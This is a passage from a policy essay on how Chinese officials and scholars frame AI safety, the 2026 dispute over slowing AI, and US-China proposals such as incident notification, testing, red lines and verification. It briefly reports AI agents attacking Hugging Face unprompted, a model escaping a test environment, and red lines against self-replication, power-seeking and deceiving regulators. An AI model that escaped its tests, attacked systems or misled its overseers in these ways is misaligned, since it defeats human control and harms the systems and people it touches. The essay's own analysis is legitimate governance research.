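Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks the consensus is partly an illusion. In a summer 2025 article, he argued that Western specialists such as Singer and Sheehan had read their own concerns into the Chinese term for "AI safety". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville replied that the standards, in the name of safety, require companies above all to protect the Party.

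His best evidence is a set of sample test questions, sold as a supplement to the standard and written with help from one of the bodies that drafted it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as an example of undermining national unity. Even academic research and public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The sample questions treat this subject as a danger to national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek suggested no programmes and described the government's work to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also praised the government. When he asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratisation, it denied that there had been any.

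Colville also noted that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December commitments had contributed to the standards, as had two scientists who had co-written a paper with Singer and Sheehan. Work on the standards had begun by February 2024, so the signatories knew what to expect. He concluded that when they promised "AI safety and security", they probably meant it in the Party's sense.

That last inference is the weakest part of Colville's case. One would expect large Chinese AI companies to work on any national standard that governs their products and to sign any industry pledge, so the overlap doesn't show that they understood the two documents in the same way. The scientists' involvement could just as well mean that people worried about catastrophic risk also advise on content rules. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international practice and that scientists are right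 to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

The standards are rules for services offered to the public, so they naturally concentrate on what those services produce. We can't learn everything the Chinese state means by AI safety from them alone. His chatbot tests show that censorship shapes Chinese models, which few people doubted, but they don't show whether the companies that make them also test for dangerous capabilities.

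Later rules have weakened his argument further. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued a policy on AI agents. Mondaq's law-firm note *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* treats the policy as a sign of where regulation is heading. The Standard reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, believes would be the first in the world. If they complete it, at least one form of loss of control will have moved from guidance into binding rules.

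Still, Colville was right that regulators first built a detailed testing system for political content. They removed the passage on frontier risks in the process. Advocates can cite many official statements about catastrophic AI risks, but not yet a test for them as specific as the one for core socialist values.

### Emergency plans

In April 2025 Xi asked for systems to respond to AI emergencies. Concordia AI found that high-level government plans on public safety and emergencies had already mentioned AI safety earlier that year, and that plans for new technical standards had referred explicitly to the risks of frontier AI.

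On 22 September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for companies that provide AI services. They cover harmful content, data breaches and attacks on AI systems, and rank incidents in four levels. The top level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines briefly mention models that share hacking techniques, but not loss of control or other dangerous kinds of misuse.

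According to the newsletter, officials could later build on the guidelines to cover frontier risks. That seems plausible, since a company with a response team and a contact for reporting data leaks could use both when an agent escapes from a test. But the people who run the system will have practised on leaks and forbidden content, and nobody has yet told them at what point a misbehaving model becomes a national emergency. Defining that point is one of the easier requests for an advocate to make, because it can be proposed as a technical improvement to a system that Xi asked for.

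### The security minister's essay

On 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published the most detailed recent account of AI risk by a senior Chinese official, in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. He was most concerned that hostile forces could use AI to harm China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). They might use deepfakes and automated social media accounts to spread political rumours and divide society, which he called "cognitive warfare". He also feared that foreign intelligence agencies would use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information.

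Chen also discussed software attacks, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious potential threats to China's critical infrastructure. He urged faster work on a national system for preventing and controlling AI risks, but he did not oppose rapid development. In Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), he summarised Xi's policy as treating innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement", and promised that strong security would promote AI's orderly growth.

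The essay helps advocates of talks, because it is harder to accuse them of exaggerating when the security minister considers AI a threat to critical infrastructure. But it also makes talks harder to justify, because Chen located most of the danger abroad. A reader who agrees with him could reasonably prefer better defences to talks with the United States, whose companies built Mythos. An advocate would have to reply, as Xiao does, that Beijing can't use defences to determine whether an attack was deliberate.

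### Which risks an advocate can raise

These documents show where official support is strong and where it ends, but they don't list the subjects a scholar must avoid, so ranking risks by how easily people can raise them involves some guesswork. Cyber misuse and loss of control seem the easiest to raise, followed by biological misuse and job loss. Military AI and openly released Chinese models are safe to discuss in general terms but harder to discuss in particular cases. The state's own use of AI for surveillance and censorship seems the hardest subject to raise.

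Local and national officials have warned about cyberattacks. A municipal official responsible for protecting state secrets in Xi'an wrote in March 2025 that AI lets people without expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape from test environments and attack real systems. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Cyberattacks become a sensitive subject only when an advocate proposes telling Americans about weaknesses in Chinese networks.

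Xi and the Foreign Ministry have named loss of control as a risk, and all three versions of the framework include it. In a 2025 interview that was otherwise sharply critical of the United States, Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, warned of both loss of control and the danger that great powers misjudge each other. Advocates may still struggle to show that loss of control is urgent. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely to happen soon. That ranking predates Framework 3.0 and Xi's speech in Shanghai, so officials may take the danger more seriously now.

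Biological misuse has been in the framework since 2024, but other official texts have given it less attention. China's white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, but did not discuss how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. By September 2026 the AI regulator was warning about biological risks, according to AI Safety in China. CISS had already published six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals in March 2026, after discussing the subject with Brookings in Munich. The contributors included the scholars Xiao, Sun Chenghao, Qi Haotian and Lu Chuanying. The culprits in these scenarios do not belong to any government, so neither Beijing nor Washington has to defend them.

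Job loss is almost as safe a topic. Wen said in his television interview, excerpted in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), that the 2025 framework had added employment to the risks it covers. The government's "AI Plus" programme also covers employment and how people will work alongside machines. But the programme exists to spread AI through the economy, so a scholar who proposed protecting jobs by spreading it more slowly would be arguing against a national policy. A scholar could propose retraining workers, or discussing unemployment with Americans as Sun suggests, without that conflict.

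For military AI, the support comes more from diplomats than from regulators. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that major powers should prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and that AI must always remain under human control. Advocates can also quote the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Scholars can use these sources to discuss dangerous weapons as a problem that all major powers share, but the sources don't help anyone who wants to criticise a particular system of the People's Liberation Army. The only evidence about such criticism is its absence, which may reflect secrecy about the weapons as much as fear of punishment.

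Chinese companies lead in releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, and officials regard this as a national strength. The 2026 framework nevertheless acknowledges that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy after release. The same paragraph also criticizes closed models as opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Wen also noted that the framework calls for tighter management of open-source safety.

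Legal scholars have gone further in public. Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin warned in May 2025 that modified open models could become "breeding grounds" for misuse, though they also wanted to exempt responsible non-profit developers from some liability. Zhang and other Chinese experts, including one from DeepSeek, later acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models in the journal Science and recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most capable ones. They seem to have been free to publish these views. The China Media Project asked why a country so keen on regulating AI still lags behind on protecting open models from misuse.

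It is less clear whether a scholar in China could name a Chinese company's model as a danger to the world. One possible example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which researchers said got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. The framework's account of misbehaving models mentions only "individual models" (个别模型), and the minister's named examples were American. These omissions suggest caution about embarrassing Chinese companies, but they don't prove that anyone forbids naming their models.

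Official policy supports government surveillance and censorship rather than treating them as AI risks. The 2025 standards make censorship part of safety by counting a chatbot as unsafe if it produces content that censors forbid. "AI Plus" promotes AI for public safety and law enforcement, according to Cowhig's summary. Chen's warning about data mining and profiling concerned foreign intelligence agencies. A Chinese scholar can object to companies that misuse personal data, because the framework lists unlawful collection of personal information as a risk. But objecting to the government's own monitoring would mean challenging political security, which Party doctrine ranks above every other kind of security.

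Colville points out that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion. Xiao, Sun and Cai Cuihong do not propose it as a subject for talks with Washington. They may be afraid to, may agree with the government, or may think that raising it would end the talks.

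## Which safety measures advocates can endorse: the 2026 dispute over slowing AI

By September 2026, Chinese officials had named most of the dangers that worry American AI companies, including models that break out of tests and models that help build better ones. But they had not said whether China would develop AI more slowly to reduce those dangers. That month, the head of an American company published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown and also asking Washington to keep China behind.

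### The September exchange

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

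By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He wasn't asking companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its laboratories. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

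Amodei wrote that developers could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to crack down on chip smuggling. He also wanted them to stop companies in authoritarian countries from "distilling" American models without permission, that is, from training their own models on the American models' outputs. He said democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

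The two countries were already arguing about distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington wanted to monopolise the industry.

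Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. On Sunday the Global Times, a Party-run tabloid, called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. The "playbook" phrase came from the Global Times, which is often harsher than Chinese diplomats, though Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes it to Xi. On Monday the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

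The US government had rejected the idea before Chinese diplomats replied. Trump said on Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before the essay appeared. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### What Beijing rejected

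Amodei had proposed that everyone slow down and that the United States stay ahead while they did. A government could accept either proposal without the other. The Chinese replies dealt almost entirely with the American lead. Reuters had asked Guo about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Poe Zhao, who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to the framing and took no position on any way of pacing AI. In the passages that foreign media quoted, the Global Times attacked "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" but did not argue for developing AI as fast as possible.

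Beijing also accepted part of Amodei's diagnosis that week. The third safety framework, which warns about AI accelerating its own progress, came out on the same Monday as Guo's reply, and Guo cited it the next day. But he did not say that China would consider slowing down on equal terms, though he could have.

In late August, a post from the state broadcaster, China Central Television, set two conditions for discussing AI with Washington, according to the Center for American Progress. The two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the United States should prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The post asked whether Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, and have third parties audit them, before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks.

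The Center thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. It cites investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, since the Trump administration's rules for frontier models were voluntary and secret. Still, if the post does reflect official thinking, its conditions suggest that Beijing doesn't oppose every restriction, since a government that did would have no reason to set them.

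Even a slowdown on equal terms would affect the two countries differently. Suppose American companies are a year ahead. If everyone stops for six months, the gap remains a year, and Chinese companies lose six months in which they might have narrowed it. If only the Americans stop, the gap shrinks to six months. Amodei feared the second outcome. He insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chip controls were one way to prevent that and made slowing acceptable to him, but Beijing attacked them.

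Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what China's cooperation on frontier safety would look like in practice if Washington seeks it while restricting the country's access to frontier computing power.

### What advocates said about slowing

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University had discussed a pause before Amodei's essay tied the subject to American leadership. People's Daily published an interview with him at the end of July, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated. He called loss of control the most concerning AI risk and noted that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. Asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't say, but described AI entering a cycle of self-improvement with no human engineers involved, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. When the interviewer remarked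 that this would take humans out of the loop, Xue replied, "That is a stage that must be avoided."

This is stronger than it may look, because Xue rejected a form of AI development outright, in the Party's main newspaper, without first weighing its economic benefits. But he did not say that anyone should slow down now, or how a government would know that the stage was near.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone further. In February 2026 he told a People's Daily commentator why safety should be the top priority with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That gives safety more weight than the "equal emphasis" of official documents. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.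 State media can therefore publish an argument for slowing, at least in English and about a technology that nobody has built yet.

Xue and Zeng had also joined a discussion of AI risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill in late April, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Chinese experts could evidently discuss these risks with American politicians who favour strict limits on AI.

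Xiao Qian, one of the most active advocates of talks, responded to Amodei's essay by questioning his motives. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, she linked his position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency news site and refers to her as "he", so its summary deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Xiao saw the proposal partly as an attempt to hold back competitors, two weeks after she had argued for cooperation in *Foreign Policy*.

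The most detailed Chinese proposal came from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어' 만들자 美에 제안* (2026) ("China proposes a 'common language of risk' to the US"), published by the South Korean news agency Newspim on 30 September, described his ideas, citing the South China Morning Post. Liu argued that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He wanted a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, rather than abstract red lines.

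For such a system to work, the two countries would need to agree on how much independence makes an AI system dangerous, which model behaviours count as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training as the risk grows. With that last question, Liu raised the possibility of a training halt at an institute close to the security services, less than three weeks after the Global Times had attacked Amodei.

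Liu gave assurances that the idea would not require the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They could keep competing, even more fiercely, while maintaining a minimum of cooperation on risk. He also wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed, and he didn't want a few leading companies to decide how the world governs AI.

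These proposals are still unusual. None of the expert views that Concordia AI collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue* after the May summit included a call for slower development. MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents Xi's Shanghai speech as evidence that China wants to coordinate, but China could do everything he asked for in that speech without delaying any model.

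### Shared vocabulary and incident notification

A common vocabulary is the easiest measure to defend as good for development, because neither country has to give up any technology. Xiao and colleagues report that CISS and the Brookings Institution had held 14 dialogues by June 2026, and that each side had published three reports on terminology. Xiao and Liu both want more of this work. An advocate can argue that clear terms would protect Chinese companies from restrictions based on misunderstanding.

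Definitions are harder to agree on when they determine what someone may do. The state broadcaster wanted to separate security threats from technological competition, and the Center for American Progress proposed to start the talks with that distinction. Distillation would immediately test it, because Washington treats distillation as malicious copying and Beijing treats it as normal business. "Loss of control" has the same problem on a smaller scale, because Chinese writers define it in many different ways, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted. If the two countries agreed on Liu's answer to when training should stop, they would be agreeing to a limit on training as well as a definition.

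Incident notification is nearly as easy to defend. Retaliation for a misread accident would probably do far more harm to trade and investment than sending a message would. Xiao supports notification, and in May Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting and early warning among suitable subjects. Zhao considers notification one of the most practical places to start, along with uncontrollable agents and misuse by groups outside any government. Washington proposed the present notification system, which Bessent announced on 20 September after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

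Despite agreement in principle, the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The development argument weakens once China has something embarrassing to report. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computer systems, prompt notification might prevent retaliation, but it would also give Washington a reason to ban the company's products. Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times also worried that the plan gave the private sector too small a role, although companies are likely to notice an incident before any government does.

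### Testing and red lines

Chinese officials and companies already support safety testing in general. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Xiao noted in September that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have stressed safety evaluation in public remarks about artificial general intelligence. The development argument for testing is that customers and foreign regulators will trust a tested product.

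Testing with Americans is harder to justify. Xiao and Cai propose that the two countries compare testing methods, so each could keep testing its own models privately. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would show a rival what a model can do and where it fails. A failed test doesn't make anyone safer if nothing happens as a result, but if the developer has to wait, testing has slowed AI, and the claim that it only helps development is no longer quite true.

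Sharing finished safety research avoids this problem. The Center wants both countries to publish their work on controlling AI, arguing that better control techniques give no country a lasting competitive advantage. Liu likewise wants mature, widely useful safety technology to become a public good. Chinese companies could use better safeguards without giving up anything, which makes this one of the few areas where the two sides' proposals closely match.

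Advocates can argue for red lines on the grounds that a disaster would set back China's growth, so the country should rule out whatever might cause one. Sun Chenghao of CISS and Cai both support red lines on AI in nuclear command, though Sun considers a total ban there unrealistic. For civilian AI, Liu prefers graded responses. He says the technology moves too fast for fixed lines, and he may well be right. Graded responses also fit the Party's principle of "coordinating" development and security better, because officials weigh the two each time the risk rises, whereas the people who agree on a red line decide in advance when development must give way.

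The flexibility of Liu's plan is also its weakness. Companies would be under pressure to keep the official risk level low, and officials who wanted a successful national AI industry might agree with them. The two governments could reduce this danger by deciding in advance which test results raise the level, but then each step would work much like a small red line.

### Evaluators and verification

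Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access to an AI company as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trained its models. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September.

Chinese regulators have considerable power, but mostly over services offered to the public. As Zhao explains, they can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms and demand a security assessment before launch. Under the new safety framework, developers should also validate safety during training, but the framework is only guidance, and the rules don't provide for independent evaluators to work inside laboratories on a continuing basis. A Chinese scholar could recommend such evaluators to put the framework into practice, and add that catching a fault during training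 is cheaper than withdrawing a finished product.

Independent evaluation is harder for Chinese advocates to endorse. The Party claims absolute leadership over national security work, so an evaluator who could publicly contradict a ministry would be new in Chinese politics. Evaluators from state institutes would be much easier to propose, but Americans might not believe them. Foreign evaluators would see trade secrets. State media have so far asked for third-party audits of American companies, and Liu also wants closer oversight of the leading developers, with American companies disclosing first. Neither request commits Chinese laboratories to admitting any evaluators.

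Verification, in which each country checks that the other is keeping an agreement, should be easier to present as protection for development. If China slowed its AI development and the United States secretly did not, China would fall further behind, so a Chinese negotiator has good reason to demand proof. Bessent has the same reason, since he rejected a pause because he assumed that China would not take part. The Center for American Progress argues that talks on pacing need mutual self-interest more than mutual trust, but an agreement would need some way to catch cheating.

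Verification is difficult because of what each side would have to show the other. To find out how large a model China was training, inspectors would need to know which chips the laboratory had and where they were. They might then learn how Chinese companies get round American export controls, for instance by renting advanced processors in Southeast Asian data centres. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that Washington would quickly close those routes. Verification is not among the measures that Xiao and Cai listed in May or that Newspim attributes to Liu, though other Chinese experts may well support it. Statements that Chinese scientists have signed abroad go further than these lists.

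### Computing power, open models and a pause

Whether a limit on computing power would hurt China depends on how negotiators set it. Suppose an American company trains its largest model with ten units of computing power and its Chinese rival has only three. If both must cut their use by half, the American company still has more than three times as much as its rival. If neither may use more than five, the American company loses half its computing power, while the Chinese company can grow to five. An equal ceiling would help China catch up, so an advocate could quite easily defend it on development grounds.

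Xiao and Cai did not include a limit on computing power in their lists, and a Chinese scholar has good reasons to be wary of one. The Chinese government has promised more computing power in its national policy, and any limit would remind officials of the American chip controls. Washington would probably also insist on a formula that preserved its lead.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the nuclear analogy trap", 2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University explain why many Chinese scholars distrust the arms-control model behind such limits. They argue that governments can control nuclear technology because it comes from a few secretive laboratories and has limited uses. AI depends on open research and becomes more valuable as it spreads, so they consider it closer to solar power. Nuclear regulators also know what the danger is, even if they don't know where it is, whereas neither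 regulators nor developers can predict the dangers of AI. Su and Jia call this "common ignorance" (共同无知).

They conclude that nuclear-style controls would slow innovation, widen the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and still miss many of the real risks. But they want regulators to control the important components through which AI spreads, rather than its final uses. They don't list those components, but advanced chips would be an obvious candidate, so their argument leaves more room for limits on computing power than their criticism of nuclear analogies suggests.

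Limits on open models meet stronger resistance. Cai has warned against using security as an excuse to restrict them, and Su and Jia consider openness essential to further innovation. Chinese companies win foreign customers by giving their models away, and the government presents this as a service to poorer countries. By contrast, Amodei asked Washington in his essay to tighten security around model weights, the trained parameters that open developers publish.

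An advocate can still argue that one disaster involving an open Chinese model would destroy the reputation of all the others. Zhang Linghan and her co-authors had already recommended more caution with the most capable open models. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts took Xi's remarks on safety in Shanghai as a hint of possible restrictions. Regulators would probably need new rules to impose such restrictions. Zhao points out that Chinese obligations fall on companies that offer a service to the public, and publishing a model's weights may not count as offering one. American companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, have also opposed restrictions on open models.

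A general pause in training has very little support anywhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Individual companies have paused training for specific reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the July incidents. Both largely resumed once they had stronger safeguards.

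Liu's question about when to stop training fits that kind of pause. A developer would stop because something had gone wrong and resume after fixing it. An advocate could defend this as routine maintenance, much as an airline grounds a faulty aircraft without giving up flying. The comparison fails if nobody knows how to fix the fault, because the pause would then have no end date.

Both countries might accept a narrower limit based on Xue's warning about self-improvement. Xue said in July that AI must never reach a stage where it improves itself without engineers, and Amodei's November essay proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A Chinese scholar could cite the new framework and Xi's calls for human control in support of a ban on fully automated AI development.

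The scholar could add that China would lose little from such a ban at present, because it would first restrict American companies, which seem closest to automating their own research. The ban would be harder to defend if Chinese companies caught up, or if automation turned out to be their only way to make up for having fewer chips. The two governments would also have to decide how much human involvement is enough, since an engineer who approves an AI system's work without understanding it is still technically involved.

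| Measure | How it can serve development | Public support in China | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Prevents misunderstandings and costs no technology | Xiao, Liu | Agreed terms can become agreed limits |
| Incident notification | Stops an accident from becoming a costly crisis | Xiao, Cai; the government has agreed to a channel | A report may lead to a ban on a Chinese product |
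| Model testing | Makes Chinese models easier to trust and sell | Xiao and Cai, for comparing methods; the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, for evaluation in general | A failed test means delay, and joint tests reveal capabilities |
| Red lines | Rules out disasters that would set back growth | Sun and Cai, on nuclear command; Liu prefers graded responses | Officials lose the freedom to weigh each case |
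| Outside evaluators in laboratories | Finds faults before they become expensive | State media and Liu, mainly for American companies | Independent or foreign evaluators threaten Party control and trade secrets |
| Verification | Assures China that Americans are slowing too | Not on the lists of Xiao, Cai or Liu | Inspectors may learn how Chinese companies obtain chips |
| Limits on computing power | An equal ceiling would restrict the leader first | Not on the lists of Xiao, Cai or Liu | Resembles American chip controls |
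| Limits on open release | Protects the reputation of Chinese models | Zhang and her co-authors, for the most capable models | Weakens a commercial strength and an offer to poorer countries |
| Training pause | Gives developers time to repair a dangerous fault | Liu, as a possible response to rising risk; Zeng favours caution on superintelligence | A pause without an end date stops development |

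### Does the principle explain the refusal?

China is behind in AI, and no government would agree to stay behind. This explains Beijing's response more simply than any doctrine about development and security. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. The threat may be less effective than he hopes, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths needed for American weapons and other advanced products.

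American behaviour supports this explanation. The United States has no official principle of coordinating development and security, and it is ahead in AI, yet Trump and Bessent also refused to slow down. Bessent's reason was that China wouldn't stop. Both governments were thinking about the race, so the Chinese principle isn't needed to explain why either turned Amodei down.

Distrust had also built up well before September. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. Sullivan has an interest in blaming China for a meeting his own government organised, but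 the later Chinese response to Amodei followed the same pattern.

Some of the evidence fits less well. Xue did not endorse a pause in July, even though his interviewer had not mentioned chips or American leadership. He may have had the rivalry in mind anyway, or he may have doubted that a pause would work. Zeng's interview shows that a Chinese scientist can favour going slowly, which suggests that the principle does not forbid it. Liu's proposal shows that even an institute close to the security services can discuss halting training, provided that the halt depends on a specific danger and both countries use the same criteria.

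The rivalry and the principle are also hard to separate. Party doctrine treats falling behind in technology as a threat to national survival, so an official who fears American dominance is applying the principle too. Zhao declined to say how much of the difference between the two countries comes from their ways of regulating and how much from their positions in the race, because each affects the other.

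Rivalry and distrust probably explain Beijing's refusal in September, and the principle probably had more influence on what advocates offered instead. Liu's graded responses, Xue's single forbidden stage and Xiao's exchange of testing methods all leave China free to keep developing AI until someone identifies a particular danger. But a scholar in a leading country without such a doctrine might also prefer such measures, and Amodei's own plan lets companies keep training.

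An American offer to slow down on equal terms, with no attempt to preserve a lead, would be a much better test. If Beijing refused that too, the principle would look more important and the chip controls less important. Nobody in the US government has made such an offer. In November, Amodei was still asking Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

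## What advocates sign abroad and write at home

Xiao Qian, Cai Cuihong and Liu Chong left verification out of the measures they proposed in 2026. Other Chinese advocates, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying of Tsinghua University, had already asked for it in statements they signed with Western scientists. Yao, Xue and Fu also address Chinese officials and readers. If they say different things at home and abroad, the difference may show why advocates present safety as protection for development.

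If advocates use official language as tactical cover, we should expect them to ask for more abroad than at home and to use the Party's phrases mainly at home. If they sincerely believe that safety and development depend on each other, they should strike about the same balance between them in both places. If they are conveying the state's message, their demands should change when official policy changes and seldom run ahead of it.

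### The joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five joint statements. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, convened the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants warned that "uncontrolled frontier AI development" could pose unacceptable risks to humanity, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Yao signed all five statements, and Xue and Fu signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

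Two of the five IDAIS meetings were in China. After the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists presented their proposals to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. They met officials again after the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. The organisers would naturally report a warm reception, but these meetings with officials show that nobody was hiding the statements from the government.

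In Beijing the signatories proposed five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

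To enforce these lines, governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. An international audit would check each country's rules, and a country that failed would lose access to global markets. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, signed this five months after China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for "full respect for differences in policies and practices". Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed too, although his company would have had to register its training runs.

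IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, went further. Developers of the most capable models would have to prove to their governments that the models were safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve that proof before any further training. The signatories also wanted research on ways for countries to check each other's claims, eventually including mechanisms built into AI chips. That request would be delicate in Beijing now, because in July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American company Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in its chips.

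Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin had meanwhile joined many Western co-authors in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and wanted outside auditors to work inside laboratories from the start of a model's development. They said governments should be ready to license the most capable future systems, and to halt their development if they showed worrying abilities. They also called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

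The London statement of April 2026 covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. It proposes that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability at which a company must test a model and delay its release, and that they put this agreement into "a legal compact". The signatories thought delay especially important for open-weight models, because a company cannot recall one after releasing it. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang both signed. The two were therefore asking for limits on open-weight models, a field in which Chinese companies lead and which the Chinese government promotes.

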